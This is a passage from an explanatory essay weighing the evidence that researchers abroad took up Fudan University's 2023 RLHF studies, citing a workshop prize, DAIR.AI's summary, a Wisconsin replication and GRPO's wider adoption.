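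Fudan's claim is probably true, since the organisers could easily have corrected it. But a workshop prize is much less selective than the main conference's awards. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) lists six outstanding papers and a Test of Time award, in a year with 13,300 submissions, and no workshop prizes. The prize shows that specialists outside Fudan thought highly of the study in the year it appeared, but not that they used its method.

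Fudan's release of its code and reward models also doesn't show what others did with them. DAIR.AI, an English-language teaching site, does summarise the study in *Reinforcement Learning* and credits it with documenting details that "aren't in the original papers but make or break training". That is too generous, because one of DAIR.AI's examples is the scaling of the KL penalty, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their coefficients.

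The best evidence that researchers abroad used Fudan's work concerns its second study. Yeh and Li, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rebuilt that study's measure of preference strength and tested it against other ways of cleaning data, which took far more effort than citing it. Fudan's idea was clear and interesting enough for others to test, but the results were mostly unfavourable and give developers little reason to adopt it.

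GRPO has drawn much wider attention than either Fudan study. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), who work at two American universities, cite InstructGPT as evidence that RLHF works and name GRPO beside DPO as an advanced method. They treat GRPO as a standard part of the field. But DeepSeek developed it in 2024 for mathematics, so its success abroad is weak evidence about the chatbot projects of 2023.
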